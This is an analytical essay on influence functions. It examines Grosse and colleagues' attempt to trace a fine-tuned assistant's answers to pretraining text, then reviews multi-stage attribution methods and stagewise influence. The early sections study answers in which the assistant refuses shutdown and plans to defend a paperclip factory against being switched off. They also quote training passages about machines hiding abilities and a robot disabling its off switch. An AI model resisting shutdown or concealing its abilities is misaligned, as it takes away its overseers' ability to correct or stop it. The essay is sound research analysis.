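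The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed their scores at pretrained models and searched only pretraining text. They considered fine-tuning harder to analyse because many parameter settings fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the optimiser and on what the model learned in pretraining, and the influence algorithms of the time did not account for this. The amount of computation required was another constraint, and the four pretrained models they used, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, were all smaller than the model behind the assistant.

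### What a score at the pretrained model refers to

Grosse and colleagues measured the behaviour as the log-probability of the assistant's whole answer, given the user's question. They computed the gradients and the curvature in the influence formula at the pretrained parameters. A positive score therefore means that one more copy of a sequence in the pretraining data would make the pretrained model more likely to produce this answer.

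The formula uses the wording of the assistant's answer but not the assistant's parameters, so the scores would be the same if a person had typed those words. The list of candidates also contained no fine-tuning data, so the scores could not have attributed the refusal to fine-tuning even if fine-tuning had caused nearly all of it. As an invented example, if the answer has a log-probability of −90 under the pretrained model and −40 under the assistant, a sequence with a score of 0.1 would move the pretrained model's figure to −89.9. The score does not explain the difference of 50 between the two models or show whether the sequence would change the assistant's figure at all.

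Grosse and colleagues write that their experiments show which sequences help to make a response "part of the model's initial repertoire for the fine-tuning stage", but that the experiments do not explain why the assistant gave one response rather than another.

Even for the pretrained model, the measure does not compare the refusal with its alternatives. A story in which a crew talks to a ship's computer might raise the log-probability of the refusal by 0.10 and that of a polite consent by 0.12. The story would rank high for the refusal even though it makes refusing slightly less likely relative to consenting. Measuring the difference between the two log-probabilities would show this, and it would take little extra computation because the influence on a difference is the difference of the influences. None of the published queries for the shutdown question uses this difference.

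### The search

EK-FAC, the curvature approximation, stores two small matrices for each layer, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It combines them and then measures how sharply the loss curves along each of the combined matrix's main directions. As a result, damping and inverting the combined matrix takes little compute.

To check the estimates, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF, the response near the checkpoint that influence functions approximate. EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA, an older iterative method, in far less time, and both did better than gradient similarity. When they used the smallest model to score 100,000 sequences for influence on the shutdown answer, gradient similarity ranked instructions for a craft project first. EK-FAC's top sequence was a talk about Spartan warriors that contains the words "as long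 as possible". The largest language model used in the PBRF comparison had 810 million parameters, so the accuracy of the scores at 52 billion, where the most striking results appear, has to be extrapolated. Grosse and colleagues also had to simplify the curvature further for the 52-billion-parameter model, which slightly lowered accuracy when they tried it on the smallest model.

The main search covered at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or about 5 billion tokens. Grosse and colleagues call this a fraction of the pretraining corpus but do not give the corpus's size, so the percentage is unknown. To make even this search practical, they compressed the gradients of many queries and kept them in memory together, so that one pass through the text covered all the queries. For each query, they also searched 10,000 sequences chosen because they shared distinctive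 words with the query. This second search is good at finding copied text but favours shared wording by design.

They also removed some results from the rankings they display. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they marked these as spurious and usually showed the top remaining sequence. They do not know whether the marked sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

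### From shared words to shared themes

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences for the shutdown answer all share short phrases with it but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to existing under their own authority. Another contains the claim that an Israeli coalition government has no right to "continue existing". A third, about investing, contains the same phrase in a remark that stock-market colleges want to survive.

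For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence is a scene aboard a spaceship whose crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind. The second follows a man who is close to dying of thirst in a desert and faces a snake. The separate search by shared words found a piece in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with one another. Grosse and colleagues see in these texts a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating when an end seems near.

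Their appendix lists the ten highest-ranked sequences, which show a less clear pattern. Four involve talking machines: the Hal scene, a list of chatbot replies about emotions, a household AI that refuses to unlock the door for its owner, and a conversation with a visiting machine intelligence. The desert story and one about aliens deciding whether humanity may survive also fit the theme. An argument about bodily autonomy shares the topic of consent. The other three are a dialogue between geometrical figures, a dispute over a truck sale, and a commentary on American intelligence about jihadists. The commentary contains the words "dependence on the continuation of", and the assistant had said that its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment. Shared wording may still explain some high scores at the largest model size.

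The same change with model size appears in other answers where the assistant spoke as an AI. In the paperclips query, a user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and suggested thinking like a superintelligent agent with a goal. The assistant proposed building a huge automated factory, defending it against attempts to shut it down, and continuing until resources ran out. This closely follows a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at humanity's expense. The table describes sequences that Grosse and colleagues chose to display and gives their scores.

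| Assistant's answer | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | A passage on machines that might hide their abilities until humans cannot intervene (0.075) |
| Its goal is to become superintelligent and gain resources | Advice on hacking game servers, with a line about gathering resources and surviving (0.229) | An article on a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch (0.088) |
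| It refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment containing "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | A discussion of how to design safe objectives for a cleaning robot (0.126) |

A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by $e$, about 2.7. The 0.075 in the first row means an increase of about 8%. That passage ranked fourth for the paperclips answer. The first was a review of a game about making paperclips, the second was an argument that we may live in a computer simulation, the third was an interview about abolishing suffering, and the fifth explained the thought experiment. The second and third come from the same intellectual circles as writing on AI risk but are not about paperclips or dangerous AI goals.

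### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues took these results as support for the view that the assistant was playing a role, imitating a kind of AI whose way of talking it had learned from stories and essays. They considered the alternative that the model represented an agent in detail and worked out that avoiding shutdown would serve the agent's objectives.

They first rule out plain copying. When they ran the search on six famous quotations that the assistant could complete, the top sequences contained the exact passage every time. They found no near-identical sentences for the role-playing answers, so any imitation happened at the level of themes. They also found no influential sequences about complex plans, which they would have expected if planning had produced the answers. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan could draw on many examples without any one of them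 reaching the top. They therefore favour imitation on the grounds that it is the simpler explanation.

The evidence about the assistant itself seems even weaker. The behaviour measure is the probability of particular words about wanting to live, and text on that subject is likely to affect this probability whatever process selects the words. Scores at a pretrained model would be the same even if fine-tuning had given the assistant a new reason to resist shutdown. The results make it plausible that such answers became available through imitation before fine-tuning, but they hardly test how the assistant arrived at this one.

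### The case for the scores as evidence about generalisation

The study is much stronger as a description of how pretrained models generalise. If extra training on the Hal scene makes the refusal more likely, the model's internal representations connect the two texts, however the connection arose. The reweighting question is the right one here because it is about how learning from one text carries over to another at a given checkpoint.

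The best support comes from a translation test. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown answer at each model size, translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English sequences against the translations. Their influence on the translations was negligible at 810 million parameters but grew steadily with model size. Shared English phrases cannot explain this, since the translated answers contain none. The result was similar for a statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

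Crowdworkers gave some independent support. They summarised the top six sequences for seven queries and described how each related to the answer, knowing nothing else about the experiment. They found most of the sequences relevant, but for the smallest model they saw no connection between a sum about babysitting wages and several of its top sequences, which were computer code. Their instructions said that the texts may have influenced the chatbot, which encourages people to look for a link. One worker connected the refusal to trade away harmlessness with a story about a slug that believes it is a snail, because some shadows in the story behave harmfully. The shutdown and paperclips queries were not among the seven, so the interpretation of those results rests on the judgement of Grosse and colleagues.

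### From "influential" to "the source"

Influence is the effect of adding a copy of an example to the training data, so influence scores don't show that the assistant got its wish to survive from Hal. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study for a wider audience, defines influence correctly, but its title could suggest that they do.

An experiment in the same study shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Grosse and colleagues invented a sentence saying that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored variations of it as if they were training data. Variations that gave the country and the office before the name consistently scored high for influencing the model to complete the statement with that name. No model had trained on any of the variations. A high score therefore shows that training on a text would push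 the model towards an answer, whether or not the model was trained on it.

Text that almost certainly was a source can also score low. When the query was Tolstoy's sentence about happy and unhappy families, the top sequence was a book review that quotes it in full, with a score of only 0.009. The discussion of cleaning robots in the table scored 14 times as high for the assistant's answer, which it resembles only in theme. This is partly because the assistant's answer is much longer than Tolstoy's sentence and so has more log-probability to gain. The model had probably also learned Tolstoy's sentence from many other copies, so one more could add little. The ranking for the Tolstoy query did put exact quotations first, so scores can help to find the source of a memorised text, but their size doesn't measure how much that source contributed.

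No single text contributes much to the shutdown answer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, including the shutdown query. An answer of several sentences carries far more information than that, so they conclude that the model learned such answers from many examples together. But influence is uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Because a few sequences score far above the rest, the unsearched part of the corpus probably contains some that would outrank the Hal scene.

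The method also misses some ways a model could have acquired the answer. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation, and large rearrangements of a model's representations. EK-FAC describes how outputs change when parameters move slightly, whereas a circuit may need several parts of the network to change together before it does anything useful. They also held fixed the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and computed influence only through the layers that process each position separately. If keeping up a character through a dialogue depended on a circuit that formed early in pretraining, the scores would be calculated with that circuit already in place and would leave out the influence of the text that produced it.

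The invented sentences show this limit too. When the name came before the description, influence fell sharply, and what remained seemed to come from the name alone. Grosse and colleagues warn against concluding that models cannot learn the reversed relation, because models might learn it during full training through changes that influence functions do not capture.

### Later work

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of interventions on influential examples, still uses EK-FAC as a workable compromise between computation and accuracy. Some evidence from grammar supports the finding about model size. *Under the Influence* reports that for sentences with words like "himself", larger models surface more of the related grammatical structures, and its interpretation agrees with that of Grosse and colleagues. But it used small versions of GPT-2, so it does not test the change they saw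 between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reused one of Grosse and colleagues' prompts with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and found that both EK-FAC and its own method did poorly. This is very weak evidence against the original result, because the model was small and there were only 400 candidate texts, compared with at least 10 million in the original search. A more serious concern is that repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because the curvature estimate depends on randomly sampled model outputs. If that also happens in larger models, the overall change from shared words to shared themes is more trustworthy than the exact position of an individual sequence such as the Hal scene.

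Grosse and colleagues ruled out retraining as a check because it would take too much computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), an influence study of grammar, checked its attributions by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. A comparable check on the shutdown answer would require pretraining a model without stories like Hal's and then repeating the assistant's fine-tuning, because leaving out those stories might also change what the model learns from the fine-tuning data.

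## Removing a pretraining document and then repeating the fine-tuning

Repeating both stages of training without one pretraining document $z$ requires too much compute for a large model, but several methods estimate the result. The hypothetical run starts from the same random parameters and uses the rest of the pretraining data, so it produces a slightly different base model. Fine-tuning then starts from that base model, with the same data and settings as in the real run. The effect of $z$ is the difference in behaviour between the two fine-tuned models.

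Let $\theta_b$ be the base model's parameters and $\theta_t$ the tuned model's. If $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in pretraining, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dM(\theta_t)}{d\epsilon} = \nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top}\;\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \theta_b}\;\frac{d\theta_b}{d\epsilon}$$

The first and last factors also appear in the influence formula. The middle factor, which we can call the carry-over, is a matrix that describes how far the end of fine-tuning moves when its starting point moves. The carry-over is the hard factor to compute, and the methods below differ mainly in how they approximate it.

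### Adding the document after fine-tuning

A tempting shortcut is to compute everything at the tuned model:

$$-\nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top} H_t^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. This estimates what would happen if the document joined the fine-tuning data with a small weight. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, reject the shortcut for models whose output layer changes in fine-tuning. A model that now outputs one of two sentiment labels no longer assigns probabilities to the next word, so its pretraining loss on a document is undefined. They accept the shortcut if the output layer stays the same, but even then it answers a different question.

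A one-parameter example shows the difference. The pretraining data are the numbers 0 and 2, the loss on each is half its squared distance from $\theta$, and the behaviour measure is $\theta$ itself. Pretraining gives $\theta_b=1$. Fine-tuning then moves $\theta$ towards 3, and we stop either halfway, at 2, or at 3.

| Fine-tuning | Pretraining example | Score with fine-tuning repeated | Shortcut score |
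|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway, $\theta_t=2$ | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Stops halfway, $\theta_t=2$ | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Runs to the end, $\theta_t=3$ | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Runs to the end, $\theta_t=3$ | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If fine-tuning stops halfway, removing the 2 from pretraining lowers the final result from 2 to 1.5, although that example's shortcut score is zero. If fine-tuning runs to the end, the result is 3 whatever the pretraining data were, yet the shortcut gives both examples large scores. Those scores correctly reflect that adding either example now would pull $\theta$ down, but they don't measure what the examples contributed.

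### Frozen layers, retrained layers and a new output layer

In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) were the first to extend influence functions across both pretraining and fine-tuning. They divide the fine-tuned network into layers $W$, shared with the pretrained network, and new output layers $\Phi$, trained only during fine-tuning.

In the simpler of their two cases, fine-tuning freezes $W$. Writing $F$ for the fine-tuning loss and subscripts for its second derivatives, the score is

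$$\Big(\nabla_W M^{\top} - \nabla_\Phi M^{\top} F_{\Phi\Phi}^{-1}F_{\Phi W}\Big)\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}, \qquad \frac{dW}{d\epsilon} = -\Big[H_b^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_b)\Big]_W$$

where $H_b$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss and the square brackets pick out the shared layers. Changing the pretraining data changes the output in two ways. The shared layers produce different features, which is the term with $\nabla_W M$. The new layers also settle at a different minimum because they receive different features, which is the other term. The derivation requires both stages to reach a minimum, but it needs no assumption about how much of the base model survives, since the frozen layers are still there unchanged.

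If fine-tuning also retrains $W$, the base model is only a starting point. Chen and colleagues concede that a strongly convex fine-tuning loss would then erase the influence of pretraining entirely, as in the last two rows of the table. They argue that real fine-tuning losses have many minima and that training settles in one near the start. To represent this, they replace the actual fine-tuning with the problem of minimising

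$$F(W,\Phi) + \alpha\,\lVert W-W_b\rVert^2$$

in which a small positive number $\alpha$ ties the retrained layers to the pretrained ones, $W_b$. Differentiating the condition for a minimum gives

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\begin{pmatrix}W\\ \Phi\end{pmatrix} = 2\alpha\,\big(F''+2\alpha P\big)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}dW_b/d\epsilon\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $F''$ is the full Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and $P$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the shared parameters and zeros for the new ones. Multiplying by the gradient of $M$ gives the score. The result is only as good as the assumption that the tie preserves roughly what real fine-tuning preserves.

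Chen and colleagues tested both versions on small image classifiers. One network learned to tell birds from frogs and then learned the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Another learned the handwritten digits 0 to 3 and then the remaining six. They removed single pretraining examples, ran both stages again, and compared the change in total test loss with the score.

| Network | Shared layers | Correlation with the measured change |
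|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Frozen | 0.62 |
| Digits | Frozen | 0.47 |
| Digits, inverse Hessians left out | Frozen | 0.17 |
| Photographs | Retrained | 0.40 |

The scores are informative, and the curvature matters a great deal. But in the version closest to how developers fine-tune language models, the correlation is 0.40, which leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be measurement noise, since the effect of one example is small compared with ordinary variation between training runs.

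Two further experiments fit the idea that fine-tuning gradually displaces pretraining. Tripling both the fine-tuning data and the number of steps lowered the average size of the pretraining scores from 0.22 to 0.15. With frozen layers, the bird and frog pretraining images had an average score of 0.055 when the new task was also birds against frogs, and 0.025 when it was cars against deer. Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the new task only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%.

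### A tie between all the parameters of a language model

Developers often retrain every parameter of a language model, so Bao and colleagues apply the tie to all of them. Fine-tuning becomes the problem of minimising $F(\theta)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_b\rVert^2$, which gives the score

$$-\alpha\,\nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top}\,(H_t+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_b^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_b)$$

The new factor, $\alpha(H_t+\alpha I)^{-1}$, uses the fine-tuning curvature to determine how much of the document's effect on the base model remains after fine-tuning. The document's gradient is computed at the base model and the behaviour's gradient at the tuned model. EK-FAC approximates both Hessians.

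To justify the tie, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters of two open language models, one with 560 million parameters and one with about 3 billion. In both, the distance was at most 8% of the length of the base model's parameter vector. This is weaker support than it seems, because the score depends on how the fine-tuned parameters would change if the base model's parameters changed, and the distance between them doesn't measure that. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum that happened to be close to the base model, the distance would be short, but none of a change to the base model would carry over to the fine-tuned parameters.

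The size of the tie is also arbitrary. Bao and colleagues use an $\alpha$ of at most 0.0001, which adds almost nothing to the fine-tuning loss. At that value, the formula carries over only about 1% of a displacement in any direction where the fine-tuning curvature is 0.01. They then drop the factor $\alpha$ at the front, because it doesn't affect the ranking of documents, and absorb the other $\alpha$ into the damping term. The resulting scores can rank documents but cannot estimate how much the behaviour would change. The scores would give the same ranking even if $\alpha$ were zero, although the tied problem would then have no connection to the base model and the true derivative would be zero.

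In the main experiment, the researchers asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned version of the open model BLOOM-560m, factual questions such as where a person was born, and ranked candidate sentences by their scores for the answer. The candidates included sentences that stated the fact, sentences that shared many words with the question, and random ones. With small damping, the two-stage score found the right sentences more often than the shortcut, gradient similarity or a search by shared words did, though it was far from perfect. With damping of 0.0001, its advantage over the shortcut and gradient similarity mostly disappeared.

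This experiment tests whether a method retrieves text that states a fact. Nobody removed the text and trained again, so the experiment does not test the counterfactual from which Bao and colleagues derived the score. Removing a document that states the fact may have little effect if many other documents state it too.

A case study with another model, dolly-v2-3b, shows that a document can be relevant to an answer without explaining it. The model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score for this answer explains that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the nineteenth century. Adding the article might still make the wrong answer more likely, because it often mentions China in connection with the cookies. But Bao and colleagues had first narrowed the candidates to texts with a similar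 meaning, so an article on the right topic was likely to score highest anyway.

A small table in the paper's appendix gives more direct evidence about where the facts came from. For three kinds of prompt, it compares how often each of the two models had the right answer among its three most likely answers.

| Prompt | BLOOM-560m (base) | BLOOMZ-560m (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence from an encyclopaedia with the answer missing | 25.48% | 26.27% |
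| A short template, such as "X was born in" | 3.96% | 19.94% |
| A question, such as "Where was X born?" | 5.08% | 45.85% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added hardly any knowledge and mostly improved the model's ability to answer questions. In the terms used above, it elicited the facts. The almost unchanged first row supports this conclusion, but the tuned model scored 46% on questions, well above the 25% that the base model reached with its best prompt. Fine-tuning could have taught the model some of those facts. Examining the base model's answers one by one, with several prompts for each fact, would distinguish taught facts from elicited ones better than any influence score.

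### Differentiating through the whole run

The tie replaces fine-tuning with a problem that has no steps in it, so its formula doesn't take account of how long fine-tuning lasted. Unrolled differentiation works with the steps themselves. With one example per step, each update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta_k)$$

If $z$ gets extra weight at step $k$, the parameters shift by $-\eta_k\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$ per unit of that weight. Every later step $j$ multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_j H_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step, because the step starts from slightly different parameters and so has a slightly different gradient. Adding up what remains of these shifts at the end of training gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight on $z$. If fine-tuning follows pretraining, its steps are further factors in the same product,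 so no tie between the two stages is necessary.

Exact unrolling requires the model's parameters at every training step. By 2024, the largest model anyone had applied it to in full had about 300,000 parameters, although MAGIC, a later method, extends exact differentiation to larger models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs fewer computing resources. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature have constant averages within each segment and that their random variation is independent from step to step.

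For a document used only in pretraining, with one segment for each stage, the score is

$$-\nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top}\; e^{-\eta_2K_2\bar H_2}\;\big(I-e^{-\eta_1K_1\bar H_1}\big)\,\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1$$

Here $\eta$ is the average step size in a stage, $K$ the number of steps, $\bar H$ the average Hessian and $\bar g_1$ the document's average gradient during pretraining. Everything to the right of the first exponential is the shift the document has produced by the end of pretraining. The first exponential, the carry-over, shrinks that shift during fine-tuning.

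The pretraining part also explains where damping comes from. In directions where the loss curves sharply, it approaches the ordinary inverse-Hessian term. Where the loss is nearly flat, it approaches $\eta_1K_1\bar g_1$, because training had time to move the parameters only a limited distance. An influence function with damping of $1/(\eta_1K_1)$ behaves similarly, so an ordinary influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

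In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the tie keeps a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ of the shift, whereas SOURCE keeps $e^{-\eta_2K_2\sigma}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\eta_2K_2=0.69$, both keep half of the shift at a curvature of 1, as in the one-parameter example where fine-tuning stopped halfway.

| Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | Kept with the tie | Kept with SOURCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
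| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Both formulas preserve the effect of pretraining in directions that fine-tuning does not change. In directions that fine-tuning strongly constrains, the tie preserves about ninety times as much of that effect as SOURCE does, so a document could rank high under the tie because of a contribution that real fine-tuning would have overwritten.

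Bae and colleagues tested two-stage attribution with image classifiers. One was trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another was trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on paintings. The scores had to predict how first-stage data affected the model's results on test images from the second stage. To compute the LDS, the researchers trained on 100 random halves of the data, 20 times each. SOURCE did well against the other methods on both tasks, and with checkpoints from a single run it typically beat methods that used ten runs. On the rotated digits, retraining without the images SOURCE ranked highest also caused more misclassifications than retraining without those chosen by the other methods.

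This is better evidence than the fact-tracing experiment because it involved real retraining. But the influence functions in the comparison had to treat the two datasets as one, which assumes that the final model is optimal for both. The comparison did not include Chen's two-stage function, and Bao and colleagues could not include SOURCE in theirs because its code was unavailable. The largest model in the SOURCE experiments had about 120 million parameters, and the experiment that used it was not a two-stage test. When only one example was removed, every method's predictions were much worse, partly because random differences between training runs hide such a small effect. Checking a score for one pretraining document would therefore be hard even with unlimited access to the model.

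### How far back the reference goes

Scoring a document at the base model ignores how fine-tuning changes the document's effect on behaviour, and a score that includes both stages corrects this. In the two-parameter model, where $B=uv$, suppose the pretraining data are two examples that pull $u$ towards 1.8 and 2.2. Extra weight on the 2.2 example raises $u$ at a rate of 0.1. This raises $B$ at a rate of only 0.01 at the base model, where $v=0.1$, but at a rate of 0.1 after fine-tuning has brought $v$ to 1. For the assistant that refused to be shut down, a two-stage score would likewise depend on the assistant's own parameters as well as on its words.

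These calculations compare against a run in which the document was missing from the start, so they concern the model's training history in a way that the shortcut does not. Through the product of later steps, unrolling also includes, to first order, any change an early document made to what the model learned from later ones. Ordinary influence functions leave this effect out. SOURCE keeps only part of it, because averaging within a segment discards the order of its steps.

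But all three methods still calculate the effect of a small change to the actual training run, so their scores don't add up to the contribution of pretraining as a whole. The scores of the two examples above are 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to zero, even though $B$ would be 0 without pretraining. If the base model is at a minimum, the scores from the methods of Chen and Bao add up to zero for any pretraining set, as ordinary influence scores do. In exact unrolling, the total need not be zero, but it measures the effect of slightly larger pretraining steps, because giving every pretraining document 1% more weight is the same as making each step 1% larger.

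Near-copies of a document can still hide its importance, as they do in leave-one-out retraining. If an ability appears only after the model has seen enough documents of some kind, a derivative calculated after that point does not show that removing them all would have prevented it. The methods also hold the fine-tuning data fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers according to their rewards, so a different base model would generate different data. None of the three formulas includes this effect.

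### Models built from separately pretrained parts

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have more than one earlier stage to consider. Developers usually combine an image encoder pretrained on pictures with a language model pretrained on text, and then train the combination on instructions. If $\theta_v$ and $\theta_l$ are the parameters of the two parts before they were joined, the effect of changing both sets of pretraining data is

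$$\nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial\theta_v}\,d\theta_v+\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial\theta_l}\,d\theta_l\right)$$

Each part has its own carry-over, and an ability such as reading a chart may depend on both. Studies of instruction data usually leave out both carry-over terms.

In *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) aimed to find a small set of instruction data that trains a vision-language model as well as the full set does. For each of the 162 subtasks in a benchmark, they recorded the direction in which training on its examples would move the parameters at several fine-tuning checkpoints, and added up these directions. They then linked subtasks whose totals pointed in similar directions and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. It found three, which they call "intrinsic capabilities" and describe as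 structural grounding, perceptual recognition and symbolic reasoning.

The score of a training example $z$ for a group $c$ is its average similarity to the examples in that group:

$$\text{Inf}(z,c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{z'\in c}\;\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\cos\big(\Psi(z,\theta_i),\,\Psi(z',\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\Psi$ is the update that the optimiser would make for an example, and the sum runs over the checkpoints $\theta_i$. This resembles TracIn with cosines in place of dot products. As cosines ignore the size of an update, the scores no longer add up to the change since the start of fine-tuning.

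The method then gives more of the data budget to groups whose examples produce large gradients, picks the highest-scoring examples in each group, and trains on the groups in order. After training on 5% of a large instruction dataset, SmolVLM-256M, a small open model, reached 107.1% of the average performance it had after training on the full dataset. Training on a random 5% gave 96.4%. Leaving out the grouping step lowered the result to 93.2%, and training on the same groups in other orders gave between 92.6% and 104.2%. Larger versions of SmolVLM did not outperform training on the full dataset. The 2.2-billion-parameter model reached 89.0% with data chosen using its own gradients and 95.4% with data chosen using the smallest model's gradients, compared with 84.1% with random data.

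These are good results for choosing data. Li and colleagues go further and describe the groups as latent skills that the model acquires from its training data. The scores can't establish this, because the sum starts at the fine-tuning checkpoints and leaves out the training that produced the pretrained parts. Subtasks in the same group push the parameters in similar directions during fine-tuning. This may be because the model is learning to recognise objects, or because it already recognises them and is learning to report them in the benchmark's format.

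A random 5% of the data came within 4% of the full result in the smallest model, which gives some reason to suspect that much of the ability was there before instruction tuning. At 500 million parameters, however, random data reached only 65.1%, so how much instruction tuning had to add seems to vary a good deal even within one model family. Testing the models before instruction tuning would show how much they could already do. To find out whether animal recognition came from the image encoder, one could pretrain an encoder without pictures of animals, join it to the same language model and repeat the instruction tuning.

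## An example that helps early in training and harms later

The two-stage formulas give a pretraining document a single score for its effect on the final model, but an example's effect can change, and even reverse, within one stage of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. Giving the dog example extra weight helps the network learn about the sparrow early in training but hinders that learning later. They therefore propose stagewise attribution, which measures influence at many checkpoints and treats the whole curve as the result.

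### Eight objects and a two-layer network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli introduced the task in 2019 to study how knowledge of categories develops. Its eight objects divide into animals and plants, and the animals into mammals (dog, cat) and birds (sparrow, penguin). Each input has a 1 in the object's position and 0 in the other seven, so it doesn't show which objects are alike. The network has to output which of 15 features the object has. That number fits a tree with one feature for all living things, two for animals and plants, four for the smaller groups and eight for the individual objects.

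The network multiplies the input by a matrix $W_1$ to get 50 hidden values, $h$, and multiplies those by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output. Although it is linear, it learns in stages, because both matrices start near zero and each can grow only as fast as the other allows. Each distinction in the data, such as animals against plants, has a strength $s$, which is a singular value of the matrix relating inputs to outputs. The amount of it that the network has learned by time $t$ is

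$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is the small starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. This curve stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. It reaches the halfway point at $t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/g_0-1)$, so a distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long. With one feature per branch of the tree, the strengths are about 3.9 for what all living things share, 2.6 for animals against plants, 1.7 for mammals against birds and 1 for dog against cat. The network learns them in that order.

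### Why the dog's effect on the sparrow reverses

A gradient-similarity calculation explains the reversal. Let $r$ be the error on an object, meaning its correct features minus the network's output. For half the squared error, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\nabla L_{\text{dog}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{sparrow}} = (r_{\text{dog}}\cdot r_{\text{sparrow}})\,(h_{\text{dog}}\cdot h_{\text{sparrow}})$$

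The matrix $W_1$ contributes nothing, because the two inputs have their 1s in different positions. The hidden values overlap positively in this task, so the sign depends on the errors. A training step on the dog moves the sparrow's output in the direction of the dog's error, which helps only if the sparrow's error points roughly the same way.

At the start, the output is close to zero, so each error is simply the object's list of features, and the overlap of two errors is the number of features the objects share. It splits into one part for each distinction:

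| Distinction | Dog and cat | Dog and sparrow | Dog and pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all living things share | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Animals against plants | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Mammals against birds | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Dog against cat | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each part shrinks to zero as the network learns the corresponding distinction. Once it can tell animals from plants, only the −0.75 remains for the sparrow. The network then gives the dog and the sparrow nearly the same output, that of an average animal, and a training step on the dog pulls this shared output towards the mammals. Training on the dog helps the cat for longer, until the network has to separate those two as well.

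The measurements of Lee and colleagues follow this order. The dog helped the sparrow and harmed the pine while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, then harmed the sparrow while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The effect of a single step should change sign somewhat sooner than the effect of a longer intervention, because the longer one also includes the help from earlier steps.

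### Influence as a covariance of losses

An ordinary influence function is awkward to use far from a minimum, so Lee and colleagues use the Bayesian influence function, in the version that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* adapted to single checkpoints. It replaces the checkpoint $\theta^*$ with a cloud of nearby models, in which a model $\theta$ has probability density proportional to

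$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

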